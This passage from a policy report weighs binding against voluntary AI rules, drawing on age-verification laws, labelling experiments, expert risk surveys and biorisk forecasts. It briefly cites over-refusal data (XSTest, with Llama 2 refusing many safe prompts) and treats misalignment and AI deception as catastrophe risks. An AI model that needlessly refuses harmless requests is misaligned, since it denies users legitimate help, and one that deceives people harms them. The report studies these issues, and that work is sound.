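The Italian studies are good evidence that a sudden block disrupts some work, but the size of the disruption and whom it affects remain unclear. They provide little evidence about safety because none measured whether Italians' privacy improved or whether people moved to a worse product.

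#### Countries where ChatGPT was never allowed

Longer restrictions have not stopped people from using ChatGPT either. OpenAI doesn't offer it in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) looked for signs of ChatGPT in scientific preprints, which are papers posted before journal review, by training a program to recognise words that early versions overused, such as "delve". By August 2023, about 12.6% of preprints showed signs of ChatGPT, and use was 7.7% higher in countries where ChatGPT was unavailable.

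Scientists in the countries with restrictions may have needed more help with English, so Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English isn't an official language. Use was still higher in those with restrictions. The restrictions can't plausibly have caused that, so demand must still have differed between the two groups. More than 80% of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, where use might have been even higher without the restrictions. The study does show that blocking a country's internet addresses does little to stop educated people who want a product badly enough.

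### Age checks on adult websites

The best evidence on how ordinary users respond to a lasting rule comes from laws that require pornography sites to verify visitors' ages. By January 2026, 25 American states had such laws in force, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). The Supreme Court upheld the Texas law in June 2025. Pornhub, the largest site, responded to the laws by blocking all visitors, including adults, in most of these states. Its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws.

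Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 American internet users. The laws took effect at different times, so the researchers could compare states that had lost access with states that had not yet lost it. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites:

- 50 hours had been on sites that ignored the law, and continued there
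- 30 hours continued on the restricted sites, apparently through VPNs
- 10 hours moved from restricted sites to sites that ignored the law
- 10 hours stopped

Brown and colleagues inferred VPN use from the time that people in the affected states still spent on sites that should have been closed to them, because the records didn't show VPN use directly.

Poor compliance by websites mattered as much as evasion by users. If every site had restricted access, nobody could have moved to a site without checks. Up to 41 of the 100 hours would then have stopped, instead of 10, assuming the same proportion of time had continued through VPNs. Better enforcement against websites could therefore have made the laws up to four times as effective, even with no action against VPNs.

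The panel left out minors, whom the laws are meant to protect, and didn't record private browsing. Adults under 25 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, which suggests that teenagers might evade the laws too. But people in homes with children cut back more than people in homes without children, so the evidence on minors is mixed.

Search data show a similar pattern. Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, estimate that three months after the laws passed, searches were down 51% for the main site that complied, up 48% for the main site that did not, and up 24% for VPNs. Searches reflect interest rather than use, so the browsing records are better evidence of how much use shifted.

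Rules in one state can also affect people in another. Researchers at Georgia Tech found age-checking services on more than 500 websites visited from New York, which has no law requiring age checks. Most of those sites fell under other states' laws and had apparently extended the checks to visitors from New York. A large state's AI law might similarly affect users elsewhere if developers find it simpler to sell one version of a product.

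#### Britain's stricter enforcement

Britain's Online Safety Act has required age checks on adult sites since July 2025, and the regulator Ofcom enforces it. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) counts more than 69 million completed checks at 32 adult, dating and social media services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. All ten of the most popular adult sites now have checks. Ofcom has opened investigations covering 88 adult services, and 73% of those services have since added checks or blocked British users. It has fined seven companies a total of about £4.4 million.

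Daily visitors to about 21,000 adult services in Britain fell by roughly a third after age checks began. The drop was much larger than in the US, which fits the compliance condition, because British websites face an agency whose job is to look for breaches. But the British and US figures don't measure the same thing. Ofcom's data count someone who visits three sites in a day as three visitors, so if that person now verifies at only one, the data show a two-thirds fall. They also miss anyone who turned on a VPN before browsing, and daily VPN users in Britain rose from 1.2 million before the checks to 2.2 million afterwards. Ofcom didn't compare Britain with a country that had no new law.

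Some people moved to sites without age checks. Ten of the 17 such sites that Ofcom followed gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to about 25,000. Total traffic to these sites stayed fairly stable, so most of the visitors that other sites lost don't seem to have gone there. TechRadar's *The age verification effect* reports Pornhub's claim that it lost 77% of its British visits and that people had gone to sites that ignored the law. Pornhub has an interest in making this claim, though Ofcom's figures partly support it.

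Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026) also tracked the devices of children aged 8 to 14. In a month, 8% of them visited an adult site, and half of those children visited only sites with age checks. Most visits lasted under ten seconds, too short to see much. Only five children who visited adult sites took part both before and after the law, far too few to estimate an average effect. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, but one 14-year-old who had used only Pornhub went on to visit 25 different sites.

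Survey answers are broadly consistent with these records. *Age verification has changed the way adults are watching porn* (Lucy Faithfull Foundation, 2026) reports a British poll in which 45% of pornography users said they had visited sites without the required checks. Ofcom cites the same charity's finding that 47% said they were watching less. Both figures depend on people being honest about an embarrassing subject, and some respondents may have said they were watching less because they thought the charity wanted to hear it.

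#### How much identity people will give up

An experiment can separate the effect of an age check from everything else that changes when a law comes into force. In *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,635 adults for what they described as a study of romantic films with adult content. Before seeing any clips, participants had to prove their age to AgeGuardian, a company the researchers had invented. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one type of check. No photograph or document left a participant's device.

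| Check | Adults who completed it |
|---|---|
| Tick a box | 99% |
| Age estimated from an email address | 86% |
| Face scan | 51% |
| Photograph of an identity document | 23% |
| The same, with a promise to use the data only for the check | 24% |
| The same, with a further promise to delete the data | 27% |
| Identity document with a test that the person is really present | 18% |

Participants who left missed only some film clips, so people who need a chatbot for work would probably put up with more. Still, the differences between methods are too large to dismiss. British users also seem to prefer less intrusive checks. At one company that offered five methods but no face scan, Ofcom found that 55% of completed checks used an email address.

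This means that a chatbot company required by law to verify its customers could lose most of its ordinary users or very few, depending on the verification method. The checks that people accept most readily are also the easiest to cheat. A tick box, for example, drives nobody away because anyone can tick it. A legislature might therefore reserve document checks for the few capabilities that could help someone cause a catastrophe.

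### Rules at work and at school

Employers can set rules for AI without any new law and discipline staff who break them. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Almost half of the employees who used AI said they had broken their employer's rules on it, for example by putting company information into a public chatbot. Two thirds had relied on AI's answers without checking them, and 56% said AI had led them to make mistakes at work. Only about 40% said their workplace had any policy or guidance on generative AI.

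These are self-reports, and they could be wrong in either direction. Some people won't admit to breaking a rule, while others may not know what the rule is. An employer could get better evidence from its own network records, at least for company computers. A ban with no approved alternative may push staff onto personal accounts, where the employer can't see what they share or correct their mistakes. An approved chatbot that keeps company data private gives staff less reason to use personal accounts.

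The largest school bans are too recent for anyone to have measured their effects. Education Week reported in September 2026 that New York City had banned pupils' use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all students. Schools can't supervise phone use at home, so the bans will probably change classwork more than homework. New York's ban covers pupils in the last year of middle school but not those in the first year of high school, so researchers could compare how the two groups' test scores change from before the ban to after it.

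It isn't clear how much learning such a ban would protect. Education Week described a Stanford review in November that found only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work, though neither use helped consistently. A ban on both uses is easier to enforce than a ban only on having AI do the work, but it also gives up any benefit from explanations and practice.

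### Labels on AI content

Labels show people how content was made without restricting their use of a product. AI companies promised labelling tools in the 2023 White House pledge, and the EU's AI Act makes some labels compulsory. Both policies are based on the assumption that people will treat labelled content differently.

In experiments, people do respond to AI labels, although not always sensibly. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, showed headlines to 4,976 people in the US and Britain. When a headline was labeled as AI-generated, people rated it as less accurate, even if it was true, and said they were less willing to share it. The effect was about a third as large as that of a label calling the headline false.

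Labels seem to do less against persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that the author was AI, others that it was a human expert, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far people changed their minds.

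Both experiments asked people for opinions and intentions. Someone scrolling quickly through a social network may not notice a label, so its effect there is likely to be smaller. A label also shows only where a text came from, while readers mostly need to know whether it is accurate. A note that a particular claim has no source would probably do more to keep ordinary users from passing on errors than a general notice that AI wrote the text.

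### Whether regulation earns trust

In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of British adults said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% about two years earlier. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) surveyed 302 people about hypothetical uses of AI, with and without a label certifying that the system met a standard. The label raised their trust and stated willingness to use the system, even when the stakes were high.

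People can support a rule in principle but object when they have to follow it. Almost everyone in one of Ofcom's interview studies favoured stricter age checks where they were relevant, but many worried about the security of their data. One participant refused to give passport details to an unfamiliar site, although Britain's data protection law already covers those details. Among active users of pornography who avoided the checks, 96% gave concerns about personal data as a reason. In the US, Gioino (2026) reports in *Americans want kids shielded from the internet* that most adults don't trust age-check laws to work.

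Voluntary promises may do even less for trust. In the AgeGuardian experiment, 27% of people completed the process when promised that their data would be deleted, compared with 23% without the promise, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment didn't include a promise backed by a legal penalty, so it can't show whether a law would have reassured people more. About a quarter of the adults were willing to photograph an identity document for a company they could not have heard of.

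Their trust would often be misplaced. Discord, a messaging service, disclosed in October 2025 that a breach at an outside contractor may have exposed the identity photographs of about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review appeals about age. Yoti, which the Georgia Tech researchers found to be the most widely used age-checking service, collects more information about a visitor's browser and device than it needs to establish age. The legal duty to check ages led companies to collect more sensitive data, which a breach could expose.

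Trust can also cancel out a gain in safety, because people who trust a product check it less. In the early ChatGPT test, 52% of answers were wrong and users overlooked 39% of those errors, so they accepted a wrong answer about 20% of the time. If a new law halved the error rate to 26% but reassured users so much that they overlooked 80% of errors, they would accept a wrong answer about 21% of the time. Regulators would do better to publish what they have checked and how well a product did than to encourage people to trust AI in general.

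### What ordinary users pay

Binding duties on developers can leave ordinary users without a product. Millions of American adults lost legal access to Pornhub because of laws meant to protect children, and Italians lost ChatGPT over a dispute about data. But a missing product isn't always due to safety law. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports that AI-written search answers reached 229 countries in 2025 but not France, Turkey, Iran, China or Cuba. The EU's AI Act can't explain France's exclusion, because France's EU neighbours are under the same law and got the answers.

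Users are also worse off when a model refuses a harmless request. Röttger and colleagues (2024) built a test called XSTest from 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of them outright, while GPT-4 refused fewer than a tenth. Both models are now old. Their developers added these safeguards voluntarily, so law isn't the only cause of over-caution. A law that punishes harmful answers and ignores needless refusals would still push developers towards refusing. A regulator could counter this by measuring both kinds of error.

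Attempts to stop evasion can burden people who never used the restricted product. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that lawmakers who want effective age checks will be tempted to ban VPNs, which many employees need to reach their company's systems. They may also want to block Tor or restrict which operating systems people can install. Lawmakers would face the same temptation with AI, since someone determined to avoid a chatbot's identity check can use a VPN or download an open-weight model.

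By comparison, the checks themselves are cheap, with a median price of about £0.06 per check at the companies Ofcom studied. Most of the burden on users comes from lost privacy and access, which don't appear in a company's accounts.

Voluntary measures spare users most of these burdens, but their protection depends on which company a person chooses. The women whose photographs Grok altered weren't protected by its rivals' better safeguards, and most had never chosen to use Grok. When a company breaks a pledge, a user usually can't enforce it. They would have to show that they were injured or that the company deceived them, which is expensive for one person with a small loss.

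A regulator can act on behalf of all users. Italy's antitrust authority investigated three AI companies over possible unfair practices and closed the cases in April 2026, when the companies agreed to be more open with users (PYMNTS, *Italy Ends AI Investigations After Firms Agree to User Transparency Measures*, 2026). Under Italian consumer law, the authority can make such promises binding and fine a company that breaks them. Unlike in 2023, Italian users kept access to the product.

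## How experts rank the policies

Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so researchers have to ask experts which policies would prevent one. Experts expect demanding measures, such as outside audits and compulsory DNA screening, to reduce the risk substantially once in place, but they are much less hopeful that the United States will require them by law. Voluntary measures can therefore look better in a survey that mixes these two judgements, even if the experts think binding ones would work better.

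### RAND's ranking of legal measures

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, reports the survey most relevant to mandatory and voluntary policies. It was a Delphi study, in which experts see one another's anonymous answers between rounds and may revise their own. Over three rounds in January and February 2025, 24 experts based in the United States judged 11 kinds of legal and policy measure for mitigating catastrophes, including cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of human control over AI.

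The panel judged voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose dangers the most promising ways to give developers a reason to reduce the risk. It judged mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising. The experts weren't enthusiastic even about the top two, and they were unsure whether most of the 11 kinds of measure were desirable or feasible. By the last round they had become more doubtful about feasibility.

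Incentives to disclose include bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and legal safe harbours, which protect researchers from legal action if they test a model in good faith. A company can offer a safe harbour by promising not to sue, but a legislature can also write one into law. The top of the ranking is therefore not purely voluntary, although a statutory safe harbour only requires companies not to take legal action against these researchers.

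Secondary accounts of the study differ from RAND's own. ThinkTankWeekly's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), a short summary on a site that condenses think-tank reports, counts 16 experts instead of 24. Delphi panels often shrink between rounds, which may explain the difference. The summary also gives average ratings of how effective the measures would be for each kind of actor:

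| Actor | Average effectiveness |
|---|---|
| AI developers | 3.3 |
| Ordinary users | 3.0 |
| Malicious users | 2.3 |

These averages need some caution because, in the summary, the experts also rated nearly all the measures as desirable, while RAND calls the desirability of most of them uncertain. The panel also had only 16 people, and the gap between developers and ordinary users would disappear if five of them changed one rating by a single point. The gap between ordinary and malicious users is more than twice as large and harder to attribute to a few people. It also fits the field evidence, in which people who meant harm often came back within weeks of a police operation.

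### Effect or politics

RAND's ranking mainly reflects what the panel thought could happen in the United States. The panel thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years, and feasibility was the point on which it grew more sceptical. Romanosky and colleagues therefore advise decision-makers to focus on promising measures that states, industry and nongovernmental bodies can carry out without the federal government.

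Politics is probably only part of the explanation. The experts also had doubts about whether most of the measures were desirable, and a mandatory standard can be impractical for reasons unrelated to Congress, for example because nobody knows what it should require. But the study is not good evidence that a voluntary standard would prevent more harm than a mandatory one if both were in force.

A made-up example shows how different the answers to the two questions can be. Suppose mandatory audits would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 30% but have a one-in-ten chance of becoming law, while a voluntary standard would cut it by 5% and has a nine-in-ten chance of being adopted. The expected cut is 3% from backing the audits and 4.5% from backing the standard, so the standard is the more promising choice even though it would reduce the risk by only a sixth as much if adopted.

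How much the chance of adoption should count depends on who is choosing among the policies. A campaign group deciding how to spend the next year has good reason to consider it. A senator deciding how to vote has much less reason, because senators' votes determine that chance. If legislators vote against a policy because of its low feasibility rating, they help make that rating accurate.

#### What has changed since early 2025

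The panel answered within weeks of Trump revoking Biden's executive order on AI, when new federal rules looked especially unlikely. Its forecast has held up so far. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and the main American advances have come from California and New York, which fits the panel's preference for state action.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median answer in both groups was a 50% chance by 2030. The median expert put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

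This is compatible with RAND's result, since blocking one release is a far smaller step than passing a comprehensive federal law, and the EU could block a release alone. But it suggests that experts no longer regard binding action as a remote possibility. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order didn't count towards the forecast because both models were already out. The government used export-control powers it already held, which are easy to overlook when judging whether Congress will pass a new law.

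The forecasters disagreed about what voluntary restraint means for regulation. Those who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision to hold back a Mythos model as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to step in. Those who expected a late one thought such restraint would replace government action. If the second group is right, one developer's restraint delays the rule that would bind the others.

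#### Feasible measures that companies neglect

Companies may not adopt a measure even when it is easy to adopt. RAND places rewards for outsiders who report flaws close to its top category, but half of the companies that promised the White House they would offer such rewards had published no adequate evidence of doing so.

No law prevented the companies from taking part, and the cost was small relative to their revenue. Reluctant companies seem to need a reason to join in, which a legislature could supply by requiring a reporting scheme or by protecting researchers whether or not the company agrees. Either would be cheaper and less contentious than a licence, so RAND's findings may support modest binding rules more than they support waiting for companies to volunteer.

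### Safeguards judged on whether they work

An earlier survey put less weight on politics. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports the views of 76 experts on 27 safeguards, covering how well each would reduce four areas of risk and whether it was technically feasible. Three safeguards stood out:

- reporting safety incidents and sharing information about security
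- audits of a model by an outside party before its release
- assessments of a model's risks before its release

More than 60% of the experts agreed that these would be effective in all four areas, and more than 40% included them in their preferred combination of measures.

Outside audits were among the highest-rated policies in a survey published in December 2024, while mandatory audits were near the bottom of RAND's list a month or two later. The panels were different, but the difference in questions probably explains more of the gap. An expert could believe, without contradiction, that audits reduce risk, that engineers know how to do them, and that Congress won't require them.

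Some experts may also expect audits to lose value once they are compulsory, because companies would look for the most lenient auditor. Responsible Care's compulsory certification had no detectable effect on accidents, which gives that worry some support. But the problem may have been what the certifiers checked, which would weaken a voluntary audit just as much.

The survey reveals little about how large the benefits would be, because it measures how many experts agree that a measure would help, not how much they expect it to help. Suppose that 90 out of 100 experts think one measure would cut a risk by 2%, 40 think another would cut it by half, and the remaining experts in each case expect no effect. The first measure would rank far higher by agreement, but the average expected cut across all 100 experts would be 1.8% for the first and 20% for the second. Rankings by agreement tend to favour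 safe, familiar measures over ones that might have a large effect.

Each of the three top-ranked policies can also be strict or weak, depending on the details. An expert who endorsed incident reporting in 2024 probably had in mind a rule that would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, but California said the reporting rule in SB 53 did not cover it.

### How much mitigation might help

In the largest of the surveys, experts estimated the probability of catastrophe with and without further action. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports this Delphi study, which was led from MIT and included 272 experts from 37 countries. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 79% of the experts completed all three. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, but each expert rated only those they knew about, so each estimate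 comes from between 34 and 163 people.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

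| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers skills such as deceiving people or designing weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI as a tool, and "competitive dynamics" covers rivals rushing out unsafe systems. These categories overlap, so adding their percentages would count some catastrophes more than once. For example, if an AI system helped someone make a pathogen, the resulting catastrophe could belong in the first two categories, and also in the third if the developer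 had skipped tests to beat a rival.

The experts thought reasonable efforts would cut the largest risks by roughly half. Even with mitigations, they put the chance of catastrophe in five years above 10% for five of the 24 risks, and at least 5% for all of them. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk management systems would treat a 10% chance as intolerable.

#### Why the estimates don't favour either kind of policy

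The experts could each decide what the mitigations were. One may have imagined licences and inspections, another better testing inside companies, and a third a mixture. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short because a precise figure, such as a share of national income, might have influenced the answers while meaning little to anyone. They accept that this adds noise to the comparison. The fall from about 21% to 12% is therefore not an estimate of the effect of a law or a pledge.

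The risk from competitive dynamics fell the most in relative terms. A supporter of binding rules might find this encouraging, because a rule for every company can stop a race that one company's promise can't. Saeri and colleagues list several possible reasons why some risks fell further than others, including that a larger risk has more room to fall. That reason doesn't fit here, because competitive dynamics started lower than the other four risks. But the starting figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 12.0% to 21.6%, and nobody asked the experts what would slow the race.

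The method may also exaggerate the benefit because the same people rated both scenarios. Hardly anyone will raise their risk estimate after reading that governments are making cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Researchers could check for this by showing each scenario to a different half of the panel.

#### Who is exposed and who should act

The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable seven kinds of actor were to each risk and how responsible they were for dealing with it. AI users and members of the public affected by AI had median vulnerability scores of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, but the affected public scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose models scored 4 or 5 for responsibility on nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did so on most of them. One participant wrote, "I cannot overstate how much more responsible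 the 'upstream' actors are."

This pattern supports placing duties on developers instead of relying on users to protect themselves. Deployers also received moderate to high scores for many risks, but Saeri and colleagues warn that responsibility could be spread so widely that nobody takes it. In the supply-chain model, for example, a minimum standard for the deployer gave the developer a reason to stop contributing.

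MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* goes further on its website than in its ratings, stating that voluntary action by developers is not enough and that AI needs rules and systems to enforce them. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that "laws, treaties, and other collective-action mechanisms may become necessary" because developers and governments have little incentive to slow down.

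The panel didn't vote on that argument, though it is a good one and much the same as the one from the race models. The researchers never asked the panel which mitigations would work or whether they should be compulsory. They asked for a single responsibility score that combined who ought to act, who is able to and who contributes to the harm. A high score for governments may therefore come more from wanting them to act than from confidence that they can.

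The MIT-led study does not list malicious users as a separate group. It defines an "AI user" as anyone who uses a system without changing it much, so a student asking for help with an essay is grouped with someone planning an attack. The high vulnerability scores for AI users make sense only for people like the student. The study has no rating of whether policies can reach attackers to compare with the low rating from RAND's panel.

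### A package of rules against engineered epidemics

The most useful estimate for comparing policies is about biological weapons, because the researchers named the measures they asked about. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The participants then revised their estimates, assuming that AI had reached certain abilities and that certain safeguards were in place.

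| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving problems in laboratory experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same influenza ability, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

In the last row, the most capable models have to be closed, their developers protect them against jailbreaks, and major economies make DNA screening compulsory. The experts thought these measures together would remove about 90% of the risk that the AI ability had added.

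Most of the package is binding. A developer could protect its model against jailbreaks voluntarily, but keeping every frontier model closed and making every DNA provider screen both require law. The measures that the biologists expected to work well are therefore similar to the ones RAND's panel found least promising. The results are compatible because RAND's panel had to consider whether such laws would exist, whereas the biologists had to assume that they did.

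#### What the 0.4% depends on

The figure is for the safeguards combined, so it doesn't show whether DNA screening or closed models would be enough alone. A legislature that could pass only one of these laws would need to know the effect of each on its own. Model safeguards keep an attacker from getting instructions, and screening keeps them from getting material. If an attacker needs both, each safeguard adds little when the other is nearly perfect, and more when both are imperfect, because each then stops some of the people the other misses.

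The scenario also assumes that the measures are in force, but they are not yet fully in force. Congress has not passed its bill on DNA screening, and an American law against open weights would not bind Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the best open-weight model. Putting only part of the package in force might achieve much less than a proportional share of its benefit, because an attacker needs only one capable open model.

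Most of the experts underestimated how fast AI would improve, expecting that it would not match the top virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already done so by April 2025. The experts' estimates therefore put the risk relevant to policy nearer 1.5% a year than 0.3%.

The experts misjudged the pace of AI, but that doesn't make them poor judges of laboratory work or DNA suppliers. More than half had experience of both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The superforecasters gave similar answers about how AI would raise the risk and also thought safeguards could reduce it substantially, so the findings don't rest only on the fears of people who work on biological threats. But neither group can check its forecast against past cases, because no one has seen how compulsory screening affects engineered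 epidemics.

### Comparing the panels

The panels agree on more than their headline results suggest. They all consider developers an important target for intervention. RAND's experts and those in the 2024 survey both favoured measures that reveal dangers through disclosure, incident reports or outside audits. In the two studies that asked for probabilities, experts expected mitigation to reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

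The probabilities themselves are much harder to compare, because each group of researchers defined catastrophe differently:

| Study | Harm | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, through dangerous capabilities | 2025–2030 | 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | 2028 only | 0.3%, or 1.25–1.5% with certain AI abilities |
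| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years | By 2030 | 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if rapid |

Part of the gap is due to the different time periods. A constant risk of 1.25% a year would come to about 6% over five years. That is still well below the MIT-led panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, but the panel's figure also covers every other kind of weapon and all cyberattacks.

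The threshold makes a bigger difference. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, or 800 times the million deaths that count as catastrophic in the MIT-led study. That study's threshold can also be passed without any deaths. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and the median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 even if AI progresses slowly. Five years of losses at those rates would exceed $100 billion, although AI would cause only part of them. An expert could therefore reach the catastrophic level by adding up the damage from many small crimes, without expecting any single disaster.

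Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when people testing the survey pointed out that some risks already did more damage than that each year. Even with the higher threshold, the chance of a million deaths must be lower than 21.5%, and the published averages don't give it separately.

#### Averages and hidden assumptions

The MIT-led study reports means and the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. A few very worried experts can raise the mean far above the median. If nine experts say 2% and one says 90%, the mean is 10.8% and the median is 2%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, so the choice of average probably matters a good deal.

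The experts' assumptions about future policy also differed. "Business as usual" rules out new safeguards. The forecasts of the institute's 2026 panel had no such condition, so they account for whatever laws the participants expected. Some participants thought that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Their low estimates depend partly on binding rules arriving in time and working, so they don't show that such rules are unnecessary.

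#### Who the experts were

People who agree to answer a long survey about AI risk are probably more worried about it than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts by email or through other participants, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered. Each participant rated only the risks in their own field, where their concern may be greatest. About 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America, and RAND's panel was entirely American, although Chinese DNA providers and AI developers matter to several of these risks.

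Experts have tended to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. The institute's 2026 survey was an exception. The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 70%, against 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters may differ mainly over the rarest and worst outcomes, where there is also the least past evidence to correct their forecasts.

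The panels are not fully independent of one another or of the other evidence on AI policy. Elie Alhajjar, who co-wrote RAND's report, also co-wrote the MIT-led study, as did The Anh Han, who helped build the race models in which voluntary commitments needed sanctions to work. Many of the study's co-authors served on its panel. When such a panel concludes that competition undermines safety, it may partly be repeating those models, so its agreement with them adds less support than the same conclusion from people who had never seen them.

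## Calculating which policy prevents most catastrophic harm

Expert panels estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but a legislator choosing between two bills needs to know how far each would reduce the danger. One way to compare them is by expected harm reduction, the fall in the probability of a harm multiplied by the size of that harm. For a single policy:

expected deaths prevented per year = P × H × coverage × compliance × effect × (1 - displacement)

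P is the yearly probability of the catastrophe without the policy, and H is the number of deaths the catastrophe would cause. Coverage is the share of relevant actors the policy covers, compliance is the share of covered actors who obey it, and displacement is the share of misusers who switch to another product or place. Effect is the share of the risk that the policy removes where people obey it, beyond what they would have removed anyway.

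Because these factors multiply, a policy that does fairly well at every stage can still prevent little. If the last four factors are each 0.7, it prevents only 24% of the harm.

Coverage must also mean the share of would-be attackers a policy reaches. The American DNA screening rule, for example, applies to federal grantees. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, violators of the version that the White House issued on 5 November 2026 can lose access to federal money for up to five years. Compliance should therefore be high. But suppose that grantees place 60% of American orders and that only 1% of would-be attackers are grantees. Coverage in the formula is then 1%, unless suppliers choose to screen their private customers too.

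### Where the baseline comes from

P is the hardest number to estimate. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, breaks it into stages for one scenario in which a lone attacker or very small group engineers a virus. The model multiplies the number of people with a given level of training by the share who could make a virus, the share whom nobody would stop, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that the virus causes an epidemic.

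Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could make such a virus today, and that 981,000 could if AI coached novices through the laboratory work and planning. The yearly probability of an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to 1.05%. This sevenfold increase is smaller than the elevenfold increase in the number of capable people because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to try.

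The stages also interact. In the model, raising only science graduates' success rate in the laboratory, from 1% to 10%, leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising only the share of them who would try, to one in a million, leaves expected deaths below 33,000 a year. Making both changes raises expected deaths above 100,000 a year. A policy that kept either rate low could therefore prevent most of the harm.

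### One example in full

In the Forecasting Research Institute's scenario where AI helps novices make influenza virus, model safeguards and compulsory DNA screening cut the median expert's estimate of the yearly risk of an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%. With at least 100,000 deaths in such an epidemic, the safeguards would prevent at least

(0.0125 - 0.004) × 100,000 = 850 expected deaths a year

The figure of 850 lives saved per year is an average over many possible years, and in most of them there would be no epidemic and the safeguards would save nobody. It is also a minimum, because it uses the threshold of 100,000 deaths. Righetti assumes 2.5 million deaths for an epidemic that takes off, which would raise the figure to about 21,000.

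If the same measures were voluntary, 80% would be a reasonable assumption for coverage, because the Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates that companies that screen DNA orders voluntarily have about 80% of the world market. If compliance were 50%, close to the average score in the audit of the White House pledge, the measures would prevent 850 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 340 expected deaths a year.

Finally, suppose that 70% of misusers can switch to an open-weight model that is nearly as capable.

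| Version | Coverage (assumed) | Compliance (assumed) | Not displaced (assumed) | Expected deaths prevented a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 100% | 100% | 100% | 850 |
| Voluntary | 80% | 50% | 100% | 340 |
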